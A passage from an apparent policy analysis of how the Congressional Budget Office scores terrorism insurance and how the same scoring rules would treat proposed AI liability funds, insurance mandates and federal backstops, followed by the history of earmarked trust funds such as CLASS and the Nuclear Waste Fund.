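Congress seems much more likely to waive the surcharges after a huge attack than after a modest one, and huge attacks account for most of the money at stake. CBO noted that policymakers might hesitate to tax every commercial policyholder after a very large attack, especially in a weak economy. This is untested because no attack has triggered federal payments. CBO has a good reason to score the law as written, since guessing which promises Congress will break would make every estimate a political judgment. But the finding of net savings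 depends on a future Congress being willing to tax businesses that are recovering from a disaster.

Earlier estimates were less favorable. In 2007 CBO expected a seven-year extension to cost $7.7 billion in spending and about $1 billion after surcharges. CBO then lowered its estimate of average terrorism losses, in line with those of some commercial modelers, and Congress raised the retention amount, so fewer attacks would be large enough to cost taxpayers anything. Neither change followed a claim on the program, and an average based on expert opinion can change by billions of dollars without any new losses.

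The scores also leave out disaster relief. CBO measures an extension against a baseline in which the program expires and the government spends nothing extra on victims of terrorism. Yet CBO expects that, without the program, a large attack would bring demands for federal help with uninsured losses, as September 11 did. Some of the program's gross cost therefore replaces an implicit liability. The explicit promise looks relatively expensive because the budget counts it at its average cost and counts the implicit liability at zero.

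### The 2026 renewal

The program expires at the end of 2027, and H.R. 7128 would extend it through 2034. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 51–2 in January 2026. It published its report, *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), in March without a cost estimate because CBO had not finished one. The committee had already rejected, 49–2, an amendment that would have cut the federal share to 70% and ordered a study of charging insurers an annual fee.

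The House passed the bill 373–15 on 29 June (ABA Banking Journal, *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Mike Flood, put CBO's estimate into the Congressional Record (2026) that day. The estimate, a single line in a table, was that the bill would raise spending and revenue by "several billion dollars" each and reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion.

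Some of that saving probably comes from timing again. The bill moves the final deadline for collecting surcharges from 2029 to 2036, the last year of a ten-year score made in 2026. The 2014 Senate bill and the 2019 renewal also set the deadline in the last year of their scoring windows. Drafters may have had other reasons for these dates, but each time the score includes all the surcharges and leaves out the claims that take longest to pay. CBO's line gives no figures for later years, so the size of the effect in 2026 is unknown.

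The deadline could also make the surcharges harder to collect. If an attack in December 2034 cost the government $12 billion, the Treasury would have to collect about $16.8 billion, at the current rate of 140%, in less than two years. A longer schedule would worsen the score, but it would spread the surcharges over more years and might make Congress less tempted to cancel them.

The bill's most visible change, by contrast, should hardly affect the score. From 2029, the Treasury could certify an attack as terrorism only if it caused more than $10 million of insured damage, up from $5 million. This should matter little because federal payments start only at much larger losses. In 2014, CBO expected deductibles to absorb most losses below a few hundred million dollars.

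The Senate passed its own version, S. 4395, by unanimous consent on 28 September (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). It too would run to 2034, but the two bills set different thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Senators have also offered S. 4395 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to APPA, a trade association of public power utilities. Neither version had become law by early December.

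### Why the budget treats loans differently

Cash scoring also leaves out the cost of waiting to be repaid. Suppose the government pays $12 billion after an attack and recovers $12 billion five years later, net of lost tax. The two amounts cancel, so the cash score is zero. But if the government borrows at 4%, the later $12 billion is worth $9.9 billion at the time of the original payment, so the delay costs the government $2.1 billion. In 2014, CBO noted that S. 2244 did not explicitly require the Treasury to recover interest.

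Congress dealt with this problem for loans in the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 (FCRA). Under cash accounting, lending $100 million looked as expensive as giving it away, because the repayments came in later years. Guaranteeing a bank's $100 million loan looked free, because the government paid nothing unless the borrower defaulted. An agency that wanted to help a business without appearing to spend money had an incentive to choose the guarantee.

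The 1990 law put loans and guarantees on an accrual basis. The government records the expected lifetime cost when it makes the commitment, after converting future payments to their present value, the equivalent sum today. For example, it might lend $100 million for one year to a borrower who will owe $107 million, with a 2.5% chance that the borrower pays nothing. The expected repayment is $104.3 million, which has a present value of $100.3 million when discounted at a Treasury interest rate of 4%. The government therefore records a saving of about $300,000 on the day of the loan.

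Agencies re-estimate the cost every year as borrowers repay or default. If the original estimate was too low, the agency can draw the difference under permanent legal authority, without a new vote from Congress.

The law left out most federal insurance, including insurance for bank deposits, pensions, crops and flood damage. The main difficulty was estimating losses. A loan has a fixed balance and a repayment schedule, and lenders have long records of defaults by similar borrowers. Insurance losses may depend on a hurricane, a banking panic or how people change their behavior once insured. The savings and loan crisis was under way in 1990, and estimates of its cost had kept rising. Congress asked CBO and the White House budget office to study whether deposit insurance should follow the rules for loans, and left it on a cash basis in the meantime. Terrorism insurance, which began twelve years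 later, was also budgeted on a cash basis.

Deposit insurance showed how a budget that records only cash can mislead lawmakers. During the 1980s, risk built up in the savings and loan industry while the budget mainly recorded premiums coming in. Spending jumped when the government closed the failed institutions and paid their depositors. In the mid-1990s, the government sold assets it had taken over, and deposit insurance appeared to reduce federal spending. The budget recorded the cash accurately throughout, but it was least useful to lawmakers in the 1980s, when they could still have limited the losses.

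### GAO's risk-assumed method

In 1997 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, proposed an alternative in *Budgeting for Federal Insurance Programs*. Its "risk-assumed" method would record the cost of insurance when the government takes on the risk. The cost is the part of a full premium that the government does not charge:

*cost = premium that would cover expected losses − premium actually charged*

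If the government charged $200 million for a year of cover with expected claims of $300 million, the budget would show a cost of $100 million for that year, whether or not a disaster happened. A bill that cut the premium to $150 million would immediately add $50 million to that cost. In a year without claims, cash accounting would instead show the program earning $200 million under the old premium and $150 million under the new one.

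CBO already calculates something close to a risk-assumed cost for terrorism. In 2014 it estimated that the Treasury would have to charge about $570 million a year to cover its expected payments under S. 2244. The Treasury would charge nothing in advance under the bill, so the risk-assumed cost before surcharges would be $570 million for each year of cover. Expected surcharges would offset most of that cost, but not all of it if they were collected years later without interest.

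GAO thought the method would give lawmakers better information, but doubted that every program was ready for it. Actuaries can estimate life insurance claims quite well, but claims on pension and deposit insurance are harder to estimate because they depend on which companies and banks fail. GAO therefore suggested publishing the new estimates beside the ordinary budget figures at first, and moving them into the budget only if they proved reliable.

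Congress never took the second step, and the main federal insurance programs remain on a cash basis. For some years, agencies had to report a risk-assumed figure as a supplement to their financial statements. SFFAS 51 replaced that requirement with an accounting rule that makes them record a liability for underpriced insurance. An agency's accounts can therefore show a loss on insurance it has just sold while the budget shows only the premium.

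GAO's caution was reasonable, but cash accounting also requires an estimate, because CBO has to estimate average losses before it can score a terrorism bill. The risk-assumed method would use the same uncertain figure and record the cost in the year when Congress could still change the premium. Lawmakers would also gain nothing by moving a collection deadline by a year or two. The method's disadvantage comes later, when agencies would have to record uncertain estimates in the budget itself every year and then correct them.

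### Whether to charge for market risk

According to CBO, even accrual accounting under the 1990 law leaves out the extra return a private lender would demand for taking on risk. The law discounts future payments at the interest rate on Treasury securities, as if risky repayments were as good as safe ones. In the earlier example, investors might want 6% instead of 4%, and the expected repayment of $104.3 million would then be worth $98.4 million. The $300,000 saving would become a cost of $1.6 million, although the chance of default is the same.

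The second method, called fair value, adds a charge for market risk, which is the risk that comes from the performance of the whole economy. Borrowers default more in recessions, when investors and taxpayers can least afford the losses, so investors want extra compensation for bearing them. Analysts can add the charge by raising the discount rate. For some programs, CBO instead multiplies the expected losses by a factor greater than one, the "loss multiple", and discounts at the Treasury rate.

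The same program can be scored as a saving under one method and a cost under another. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* covers 94 programs that plan to make or guarantee $1.9 trillion in loans.

| New loans and guarantees in 2027 | Standard method | Fair value |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage guarantees by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | saves $12.5 billion | costs $3.9 billion |
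| Department of Housing and Urban Development | saves $8.7 billion | costs $8.1 billion |
| Student loans | costs $3.6 billion | costs $13.7 billion |
| Everything else | costs $2.3 billion | costs $26.2 billion |
| Total | saves $15.3 billion | costs $51.9 billion |

Both columns use the same forecasts of lending, repayments and defaults. The whole $67.2 billion difference comes from the charge for market risk.

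CBO regards fair value as more comprehensive and thinks it helps lawmakers compare policies. Supporters of fair value also criticize the standard method because it records a saving when the government buys a loan at its market price. Buying the loan in the example from a bank for $98.4 million would only move a risk from the bank's shareholders to taxpayers, but the budget would value the loan at $100.3 million and record an immediate saving of $1.9 million.

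GAO argued against fair-value accounting in a 2016 report on credit programs. It said the budget is meant to track money the government pays and receives, and the government never pays the market-risk charge. If the forecasts are right, the 2027 loans will on average save $15.3 billion in present value, and the $51.9 billion cost will never appear in the Treasury's accounts. Fair value would also make lending look worse than other programs, because the budget adds no such charge to unemployment benefits, which also rise in recessions.

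The standard method is better for estimating how much the government will need to borrow, while fair value is better for deciding whether taxpayers should bear a risk at all, because it includes the harm of losing money in a bad year. CBO publishes both, which seems sensible, though only the standard figure goes into the budget for most programs.

For insurance, the charge should depend on whether the losses would coincide with a weak economy. A terrorist attack that did $1 billion of damage would have little effect on the economy, so it would add almost no market risk. A $100 billion attack might cause a recession. In the first example in this section, if investors counted each dollar lost in the $100 billion outcome as three, the average cost would rise from $230 million a year to $430 million. An expected-value score omits this adjustment, so it may understate the cost of a promise that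 pays out only in the worst years.

Congress has occasionally required a charge for market risk, as it did in the 2008 law that rescued the banks and in a 2009 law that raised the American commitment to the International Monetary Fund by about $108 billion. Because the IMF had a long record of repaying its members, a ten-year score based only on cash flows could have been close to zero. With the charge for market risk, CBO put the cost at about $5 billion, a little under 5% of the commitment.

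## How scoring rules would treat an AI fund, an insurance mandate and a public backstop

CBO does not appear to have scored any bill that would set up an AI liability fund, make developers carry insurance or commit the government to paying for AI disasters. The nearest estimate is CBO's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which concerns model theft. CBO expected that bill to change automatic spending and revenue by less than $500,000 each over ten years, and to cost $35 million through 2031 if Congress appropriated the money. The results below therefore apply CBO's conventions to the liability proposals using an invented risk, and are not official scores.

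### Two American proposals and a Chinese reserve

Trout's 2024 plan, which he calls the AI Disaster Insurance Program, would have the government insure developers directly and charge them a fee for very large training runs. He leaves out private insurers so that the fee influences developers' decisions. Developers would have to join above a threshold of "effective compute" (the number of operations multiplied by an estimate of how efficient the training methods are).

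The fee is supposed to follow the risk. Trout contrasts it with the fees nuclear operators paid for government indemnity, which were calculated by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more carefully. To estimate the risk from AI, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers, and pay them under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question, such as how likely a model of a given size is to cause a certain disaster, and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts choose "above 1%" when the group predicted only 20% would, those experts get the bonus. People tend to treat their own view as a sign of what others think, so in theory experts can expect to earn the most by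 answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

Developers would still gain by understating the danger. Trout would either make the bonuses very large or ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, and he would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. But the method can only make experts honest, so if they sincerely agreed on a 1% risk and the true figure was 2%, the fee would be half what it should be. CBO also relies on expert opinion for terrorism, so it might well use the same 1% and find that the fees covered the program's expected cost.

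CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop but hold it until better data exist. The first steps would be to build a shared database of AI incidents and map the losses that private policies no longer cover. The statute would define in advance which failures of a widely used model count, how large the combined losses must be and which official certifies the event. As a warning on this point, CSIS cites the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They did not settle until January 2024.

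Fathom, a nonprofit, paid for the CSIS report and developed the idea of independent verification organizations, which the report urges governments to license. That is a reason to treat the report's case for verification with more caution than its case for a backstop. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which CSIS relies on for its dollar figures, has 37 authors, one of whom works at Fathom.

Those figures need correcting. CSIS says *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches an AI backstop with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool "in the low tens of billions". In the report's text, Trout and colleagues give $500 million as the first layer of the Price-Anderson Act and about $13 billion as the second. Their "low tens of billions" is an estimate of the largest AI catastrophe that private markets could absorb, not the size of a pool. CSIS may have taken its numbers from the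 report's diagram of an AI coverage tower, but the diagram's proportions are labeled illustrative. Nobody has yet proposed and justified dollar amounts for the layers of an AI backstop.

Trout and colleagues suggest that a government might require security measures, disclosure and perhaps premiums in return for its promise. They add that the government could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, which no private evaluator could produce. This seems one of the better arguments for a public role, because the scores would also improve the pricing of the private layers.

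China has begun building reserves for insurers instead of a backstop for victims. According to CSIS, four Chinese government bodies issued 20 guidelines on "sci-tech insurance" on 2 March 2026, which list AI as a priority alongside chips, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. The guidelines call for a coordinated national system of risk reserves to support specialized policies, with pilots in the Beijing region, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed copyright or misused someone's likeness.

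CSIS treats the guidelines as industrial policy meant to speed up adoption, and that reading fits the losses PICC covers. CSIS does not say how large the reserves will be or who will pay into them, so its account lacks the detail needed to score them. A state that owns its largest property insurer also carries an implicit liability if claims exceed the reserves, even if the guidelines assign the cost to someone else.

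### One risk, with the money arriving at different times

Suppose AI systems have a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss, and the government promises to cover such a loss throughout the ten-year budget window. The expected cost is $200 million for each year of cover, or $2 billion in all. The government pays claims in five equal annual installments, starting in the year of the disaster. The example ignores inflation and interest.

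If the disaster came in one of the first six years, the government would finish paying before the window closed. A disaster in year seven would leave one payment outside the window, a disaster in year eight would leave two, and so on. Expected spending inside the window is therefore

*6 × $200 million + $160 million + $120 million + $80 million + $40 million = $1.6 billion*

The other $400 million falls later. For later decades, CBO's standard form shows only whether a bill would raise automatic spending or deficits by more than set thresholds in any of the next four. The backstop's entry for spending would be "< $2.5 billion", the same as the model-theft bill's.

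CSIS argues that its backstop would cost nothing if private insurers turn out to cope with AI, because it would never pay out. The government may end up spending nothing, but CBO would still score a cost because it averages over every outcome. This promise has a 90% chance of paying nothing in ten years, and its score is $1.6 billion.

The score depends heavily on how much the layers below the government cover, although CSIS thinks the precise amounts matter less than the order in which people pay. If developers and insurers covered the first $13.5 billion, as in Trout and colleagues' figures for nuclear power, the government would owe $6.5 billion after the disaster and the score would fall to $520 million. If the industry pool held $20 billion, the government would owe nothing on this loss.

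An advance levy of $200 million a year could pay for the full promise. It raises $2 billion over ten years, which matches expected claims. Because $400 million of those claims fall after the ten-year window, the bill appears to cut deficits by that amount.

Congress could choose a retrospective assessment instead, under which the government pays first and bills the industry afterwards. Suppose it collects in five equal yearly parts, starting two years after the disaster. It would then recover everything inside the window only for disasters in the first four years:

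*4 × $200 million + $160 million + $120 million + $80 million + $40 million = $1.2 billion*

Developers eventually repay the full amount, but the bill appears to add $400 million to deficits. The scores of the two charges differ by $800 million, even though both collect the same amount from the same companies.

The levy calculation also assumes that the Treasury lends the fund whatever it lacks. If a disaster struck in year three, the fund would hold $600 million and owe a first payment of $4 billion. If the law barred the fund from borrowing, it could pay only what it had collected, at most $2 billion by year ten. Given a 9.6% chance of a disaster in that time, expected spending would fall from $1.6 billion to about $190 million. A sponsor could therefore improve the score by $1.4 billion by adding one sentence to the bill that bars borrowing, but victims of a disaster would then go without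 at least $18 billion.

### The tax offset

This section has so far counted the levy in full, but CBO would subtract about a quarter to offset lost income and payroll tax, as it does with terrorism surcharges. In CBO's own example, greenhouse gas permits that raised $100 billion from companies would bring in $75 billion after this offset. CBO treats such permits as a tax because they have the same economic effects, so Congress could not avoid the offset by selling developers a license to train large models. CBO would subtract the effect of any change in behavior separately. If the levy led developers to train a tenth less, CBO would apply the offset to the remaining revenue.

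A 25% offset reduces the levy's net revenue from $2 billion to $1.5 billion. With $1.6 billion of spending, the bill adds $100 million to deficits instead of cutting them by $400 million.

The exact rate varies by year. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Income and Payroll Tax Offsets to Changes in Excise Tax Revenues* (2023) put it at about 24% through 2025 and at 26% to 27% for most of the following years. The committee, which estimates the revenue effects of tax bills for Congress, expected the rise because many tax cuts were due to expire after 2025. Congress extended most of those cuts in 2025, so current rates are probably closer to 24%. The difference hardly affects the example, because any offset above 20% turns the saving into a cost.

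A 2026 road bill, for example, would charge owners of electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles an annual fee. The fee would raise about $17 billion over ten years but only $12.4 billion after the offset, roughly a quarter less, as expected, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *CBO Says House Surface Bill Needs $150B GF Transfer Through 2031* (2026).

If Congress put that fee into the Highway Trust Fund, the fund would get credit for the full $17 billion because, as CBO (2023) explained in answer to a congressman's question, the lost income and payroll tax comes out of the rest of the budget. An AI fund would work the same way. Its managers would expect to collect $2 billion and spend $1.6 billion by year ten, and could report a $400 million surplus, while CBO would report that the law had added $100 million to the deficit. Both figures would be correct, so members of Congress could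 cite either one when arguing about whether the industry was paying its own way.

Congress would have to charge more than the expected claims to cover the lost tax as well. A levy of about $213 million a year would balance the ten-year score, and about $267 million a year would balance the program over its whole life. A retrospective assessment would have to collect $133 for every $100 the government has paid, which is close to what Congress has done with terrorism surcharges.

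Putting the levy in a trust fund can make the program look more expensive when it comes up for renewal. About 70% of federal excise tax revenue goes to trust funds, and the law requires CBO to assume that excise taxes dedicated to trust funds continue past their expiry date. CBO assumes that terrorism insurance will end on schedule. Suppose an AI levy and an AI backstop both ran for five years, and CBO treated the backstop like terrorism insurance. At renewal, the levy would already be in CBO's forecast and would count as no new money, while the claims would count in full. A package that looked nearly balanced at the start would then show $1 billion of unfunded spending over its second five years of cover.

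### Revenue or offsetting receipt

All this depends on the levy counting as revenue. Since a presidential commission reported on budget concepts in 1967, the federal budget has sorted incoming money by how the government obtains it. Revenue is money the government collects through its sovereign power, such as taxes and fines. Payments for things it sells more or less as a business would, such as flood insurance or entry to a national park, are offsetting receipts, which the budget subtracts from spending.

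Estimators generally apply the tax offset only to charges classified as revenues. If CBO treated the AI charge as an offsetting receipt instead, the full $2 billion would reduce spending. The bill would then cut ten-year deficits by $400 million instead of adding $100 million, even though developers would pay the same amount and victims would have the same protection.

Trout's fee has features of both. Developers get something valuable in return, since the government takes over their liability, but they cannot refuse to buy. Trout also describes the fee as a Pigouvian tax, a tax set equal to the harm an activity does to others. Because the fee is compulsory, it would probably count as revenue. But practice is not fully consistent. Banks can hardly avoid deposit insurance, yet the budget subtracts their premiums from spending. Congress has also specified the classification in some laws that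 charge companies for the cost of regulating them.

Making the program voluntary would strengthen the case for classifying the fee as an offsetting receipt, which would improve the program's score. But a voluntary program would attract mainly the developers that expect the largest liabilities, so it would probably lose more money than a mandatory one.

How Congress spends the fees matters even more than what it calls them. Trout recommends spending them on public purposes such as safety research, using a matching formula called quadratic financing. Each project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula therefore directs more public money to research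 that many developers want. Trout would guard against companies colluding to fund one another's projects.

It may be a good way to choose research, but money spent on research cannot also pay claims. If Congress spent the whole $200 million a year on research, the program would have $3.6 billion in expected spending inside the window and $1.5 billion in revenue after the offset. It would add $2.1 billion to deficits, more than a free backstop would. Trout's fee could still make developers more careful, but it would not pay for the insurance. A sponsor who said it funded both the research and the insurance would be counting the money twice.

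### A promise that needs a later vote

The way a law provides money can keep a program's entire cost out of the pay-as-you-go tally. Some laws commit the government to pay without another vote, as Social Security law does. CBO calls this direct spending and counts it when Congress passes the law, and the pay-as-you-go rules apply to it. Other laws only permit spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money later. CBO reports that cost separately, and the tally excludes it.

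Commercial space launches have relied on a promise of the second kind since 1988. A launch company must buy insurance against injuries and damage to outsiders, covering the largest loss that regulators consider reasonably likely, up to $500 million. If claims exceed the insurance, the government may pay the excess, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. The company is responsible for anything above that.

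Under the law, the middle layer depends on a later decision by Congress. After a disaster, the president would send Congress a plan for paying the claims, and Congress would have to provide the money, which it has never had to do. Until Congress votes, the promise creates no automatic spending, and a bill to extend it adds nothing to the pay-as-you-go tally.

An AI backstop with the same condition would score zero, while the automatic version scores $1.6 billion. CBO might show an amount on the line for spending subject to appropriation, but in the model-theft estimate that line stops after 2031, and the ten-year column is marked "not estimated". Expected payments on the AI backstop over the first five years are only $600 million.

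Launch companies and their insurers evidently value the weaker promise, and a Congress that had written a procedure for compensating victims would find it awkward to refuse to pay. But a lender deciding whether to finance an AI company would still have to guess how a future Congress would feel about that company in the weeks after a disaster. The condition also removes one of the main advantages of acting before a disaster, which is that victims know where the money will come from.

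A bill's wording matters because a promise to pay can bind the government even when Congress has not provided the money. The Affordable Care Act said that the government "shall pay" health insurers part of their losses in the first years of the new insurance markets. Congress later blocked most of the funds, the insurers sued, and in 2020 the Supreme Court held that the government owed them the money, about $12 billion. The launch law avoids this by making payment depend on later legislation. If an AI bill used "shall pay" without that condition, CBO would have good reason to count the cost from the start.

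### Why private premiums usually stay outside the budget

Under an insurance mandate, a developer pays an insurer, and the insurer pays victims. The federal government requires the first payment but never handles the money, so CBO would normally record neither premiums nor claims. Enforcing the mandate would need an appropriation, and tax revenue might change slightly, since premiums reduce developers' taxable profits and increase insurers' income.

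The exception comes from health insurance. Under President Clinton's 1993 health proposal, regional alliances would have collected compulsory premiums and passed them to private health plans. In February 1994, CBO concluded that the premiums belonged in the federal budget as revenue and the alliances' payments as spending, because the arrangement rested on the government's sovereign power. In a memorandum that August, it considered a simpler rule that would make people buy insurance themselves. It noted that such a rule would be unusual in both applying to people simply as members of society and requiring them to buy a specific product that the federal government heavily regulated.

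CBO returned to the question in 2009, during the debate over the Affordable Care Act. Its test, set out in May, was whether insurance would become an "essentially governmental program", with tight federal control and little choice for buyers and sellers, or would leave real flexibility over products, prices and the number of sellers. In December, senators were considering a rule that insurers spend at least 90% of premiums on medical care or refund the difference. CBO said that this rule, together with the rest of the bill, would bring all the premiums into the budget, but that minimums of 80% for individuals and small groups and 85% for large groups, which Congress later enacted, would not.

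An AI mandate would start far from that line. It would apply to a few companies as a condition of doing a particular kind of business, as existing mandates do for truckers and nuclear operators. Weil's version, in which the government sets a minimum amount and insurers decide the rest, leaves plenty of choice. Trout's preferred version leaves less because it would ban exclusions for catastrophes, limit captives and push toward a single mutual, which are the kind of controls CBO looks for.

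Even so, Trout's mandate would probably stay outside the federal budget. Nuclear operators have to carry liability insurance and in practice buy it from one pool, yet their premiums are not federal revenue. The mandate would be more likely to count if the government also set the price, collected the premiums or decided how much of them insurers had to pay out. If it did count, and five developers each paid $150 million a year for $2 billion of cover, as in the earlier example of a mutual, the budget would include about $7.5 billion of premiums over ten years and a similar amount of spending. The deficit would barely change, but opponents could cite CBO and call the mandate a $7.5 billion tax.

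Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995, CBO does give Congress an estimate of a mandate's direct cost to the private sector, and says whether it would exceed a threshold in any of the first five years. The threshold rises with inflation. It was $152 million in 2014, when CBO (2014) found that the terrorism bill would exceed it in every year that policyholders paid a surcharge, and about $200 million by the mid-2020s. The AI mandate would cost developers $750 million a year, less whatever they already spend on cover that satisfies the law, so it would almost certainly exceed the threshold.

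Exceeding the threshold has few consequences. CBO reports the estimated cost of the mandate separately from the deficit figures, and no budget rule requires Congress to offset it. A member can object if a committee brings a bill to the floor without the estimate, but can object to the size of the cost only for mandates on state and local governments, not those on private companies. A legislature that wants developers to pay for AI harms therefore has a strong budgetary reason to prefer a mandate to a levy, even if a levy would protect victims better.

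### The zero for doing nothing

A score measures the change from current law. Current law does not oblige the government to compensate the victims of an AI disaster, so leaving the law unchanged scores as zero. The table compares that choice with the others, assuming the same 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion loss and a 25% offset wherever a charge counts as revenue.

| Design | Effect on ten-year deficits | Effect over all years | What victims could count on |
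|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | none | none | What the developer and any insurer can pay |
| Mandate for $2 billion of private cover | almost none | almost none | A $2 billion policy, plus the developer's own assets |
| Backstop that needs a later appropriation | none | none | The same as with no new law, plus whatever Congress votes |
| Automatic backstop, no charge | adds $1.6 billion | adds $2.0 billion | Full payment |
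| Automatic backstop, levy counted as revenue | adds $0.1 billion | adds $0.5 billion | Full payment |
| Automatic backstop, levy counted as an offsetting receipt | cuts $0.4 billion | none | Full payment |
| Automatic backstop, retrospective assessment | adds $0.7 billion | adds $0.5 billion | Full payment |
| Levy and a fund that cannot borrow | cuts $1.3 billion | cuts $1.3 billion | $2 billion at most from the fund |

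The fund that cannot borrow gets the best score, but it could pay only a tenth of the loss. Among the designs that pay victims in full, the levy and the retrospective assessment would each eventually cost taxpayers $500 million, but the assessment looks seven times as expensive over ten years. A committee that had to keep its bill from adding to the deficit would therefore have a strong reason to pick the levy, and might never consider which charge would make developers more careful.

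The zero in the first row is the least realistic number in the table. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that Congress would vote $8 billion in relief after a $20 billion disaster with no program in place. The expected cost of that relief is 1% × 75% × $8 billion, or $60 million a year, and $600 million over ten years. Nobody can estimate that probability with any confidence, but zero is surely too low.

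Against that more realistic starting point, the levy-funded backstop saves taxpayers $100 million over its life instead of costing them $500 million, because developers would pay for most of what taxpayers would otherwise have given in relief. The free backstop still costs $1.4 billion. Counting implicit liabilities therefore strengthens the case for a levy-funded backstop much more than the case for a free one.

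CBO would leave the $600 million out because it scores the law as written, just as it assumes the Treasury will collect terrorism surcharges. Otherwise any sponsor could claim savings from relief that Congress had not approved. CBO could still describe the likely pressure for relief, as it has done for terrorism, or publish an illustrative range beside the official score.

The relief might never count under the budget rules either. Congress can designate spending as an emergency requirement, which keeps it out of the pay-as-you-go tally, and it commonly does so after disasters. Lawmakers who set up a backstop in advance would need $1.6 billion in savings or new revenue to keep the tally balanced, but they could spend $8 billion after a disaster with no offset if they designated it as an emergency.

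## Why some liability funds and guarantees last and others are cut or lapse

An AI fund might not face its first large claim for decades. In that time, Congress could spend the fund's money on something else, let the levy expire or refuse to pay. No AI fund has existed long enough to test this, so the evidence comes from American programs for other risks.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik's *Putting Trust in the US Budget* (2000) examines federal trust funds, the accounts that record earmarked taxes and the spending they are meant to support. He argues that officeholders use them mainly to reduce political uncertainty and to bind their successors. In his view, promises can last in a democracy even though any law can be repealed, and inherited commitments still leave politicians some real choice. Trust funds have made politicians keep long-term promises, partly because supporters can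 say that people have a moral right to the money. But Patashnik calls them "weak instruments for prefunding", because the government has not really put the resources aside.

The law requires every federal trust fund except the one for railroad pensions to invest its balance in government securities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Trust Funds and the Budget* (2010). The Treasury spends the cash and owes the fund that amount. When claims arrive, the Treasury has to tax, borrow or cut other spending to repay the fund. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a budget research group, points out that trustees of a private trust instead hold and invest assets for its beneficiaries.

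Public support is not enough to create such a fund. *Putting Trust in the US Budget* recounts that in 1980 Congress accepted President Carter's tax on oil companies' windfall profits but refused to dedicate the money to an energy trust fund, although 85% of people in one survey liked the idea.

Richard Reeves of the Brookings Institution explains in *Ulysses goes to Washington* (2015) that a government can make such a promise harder to break but never absolute, because it can always change its own laws. Patashnik concludes that these devices work best when they use politicians' ordinary incentives instead of trying to override them. If he is right, a fund's survival should depend less on accounting than on who pays, who benefits and how soon each group notices.

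### CLASS and the premiums that came first

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a voluntary federal insurance plan for long-term care, called CLASS. Members would generally pay premiums for five years before they could claim a cash benefit, at least $50 a day, if they became disabled. The Congressional Budget Office (2009) estimated these cash flows for the Senate's version of the plan:

| Billions of dollars | 2012 | 2015 | 2019 | 2010–2019 |
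|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | 6.6 | 11.5 | 11.8 | 87.6 |
| Benefits | 0 | 0 | 5.2 | 14.1 |
| Administration, less savings in Medicaid | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Reduction in the deficit | 6.4 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 72.5 |

CBO expected that by its third decade CLASS would add tens of billions of dollars to deficits every ten years, even though the law required premiums that would keep it solvent for 75 years. The plan relied on interest from its Treasury securities, and the budget does not count interest that one part of the government pays to another.

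An AI fund would have the same problem. If it collected $1 billion a year for ten years and earned 4% a year, it could pay $12 billion of claims in year eleven. The budget would show a $10 billion saving followed by a $12 billion cost, and critics could call a fully funded program a drain on taxpayers.

In the final score, CLASS was expected to save about $70 billion, nearly half of the savings expected from the whole health law. The flattering score surely helped supporters, but Congress did not need it to balance the bill. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that supported the law, noted that the law would still have cut deficits by $73 billion without CLASS. Pay-as-you-go rules also excluded the plan's premiums.

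CLASS failed because of adverse selection, since the people most likely to join were those who expected to need care. The law also barred the government from using taxpayers' money to pay benefits. CBO had assumed an average premium of $123 a month, but in 2011 the health department estimated $235 to $391 for the basic plan, even if 2% of eligible people joined (Colello and Mulvey, 2013, *Community Living Assistance Services and Supports (CLASS)*). That October the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, told Congress that she saw no viable way to start the plan.

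Her announcement also changed the estimated cost of repeal. CBO's March 2011 forecast included $81 billion of net receipts from CLASS over ten years, so repeal would have appeared to cost about that much. After the announcement, CBO removed the receipts from its forecast and estimated that ending CLASS would cost nothing (Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1173 Fiscal Responsibility and Retirement Security Act of 2011* (2012)). The House voted 267–159 for repeal in February 2012 (Social Security Administration's *House Passes H.R. 1173* (2012)), and Congress completed the repeal in January 2013.

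The score may therefore have protected CLASS for a while, but it could not make the plan viable. The solvency rule worked as intended, stopping the plan before anyone had paid a premium. A compulsory AI levy would avoid adverse selection, but it could still look like an easy source of savings in the years before a disaster.

### Full accounts that pay for little

Under a 1982 law, utilities paid the Nuclear Waste Fund a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear power, about $750 million a year, and the Department of Energy promised to start removing their used fuel by 1998. The department still has not started. By September 2015, utilities had paid $21.6 billion in fees and the department had spent $7.6 billion from the fund (Kim Cawley, CBO, *The Federal Government's Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act*, 2015).

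The fees reduced the deficit in the years when utilities paid them. If Congress now used the balance to build a waste site, those old receipts would not offset the new spending in the budget, so the government would have to find the money again even though utilities had already paid for the service. The spending would also need annual appropriations, for which it would compete with every other program funded that way.

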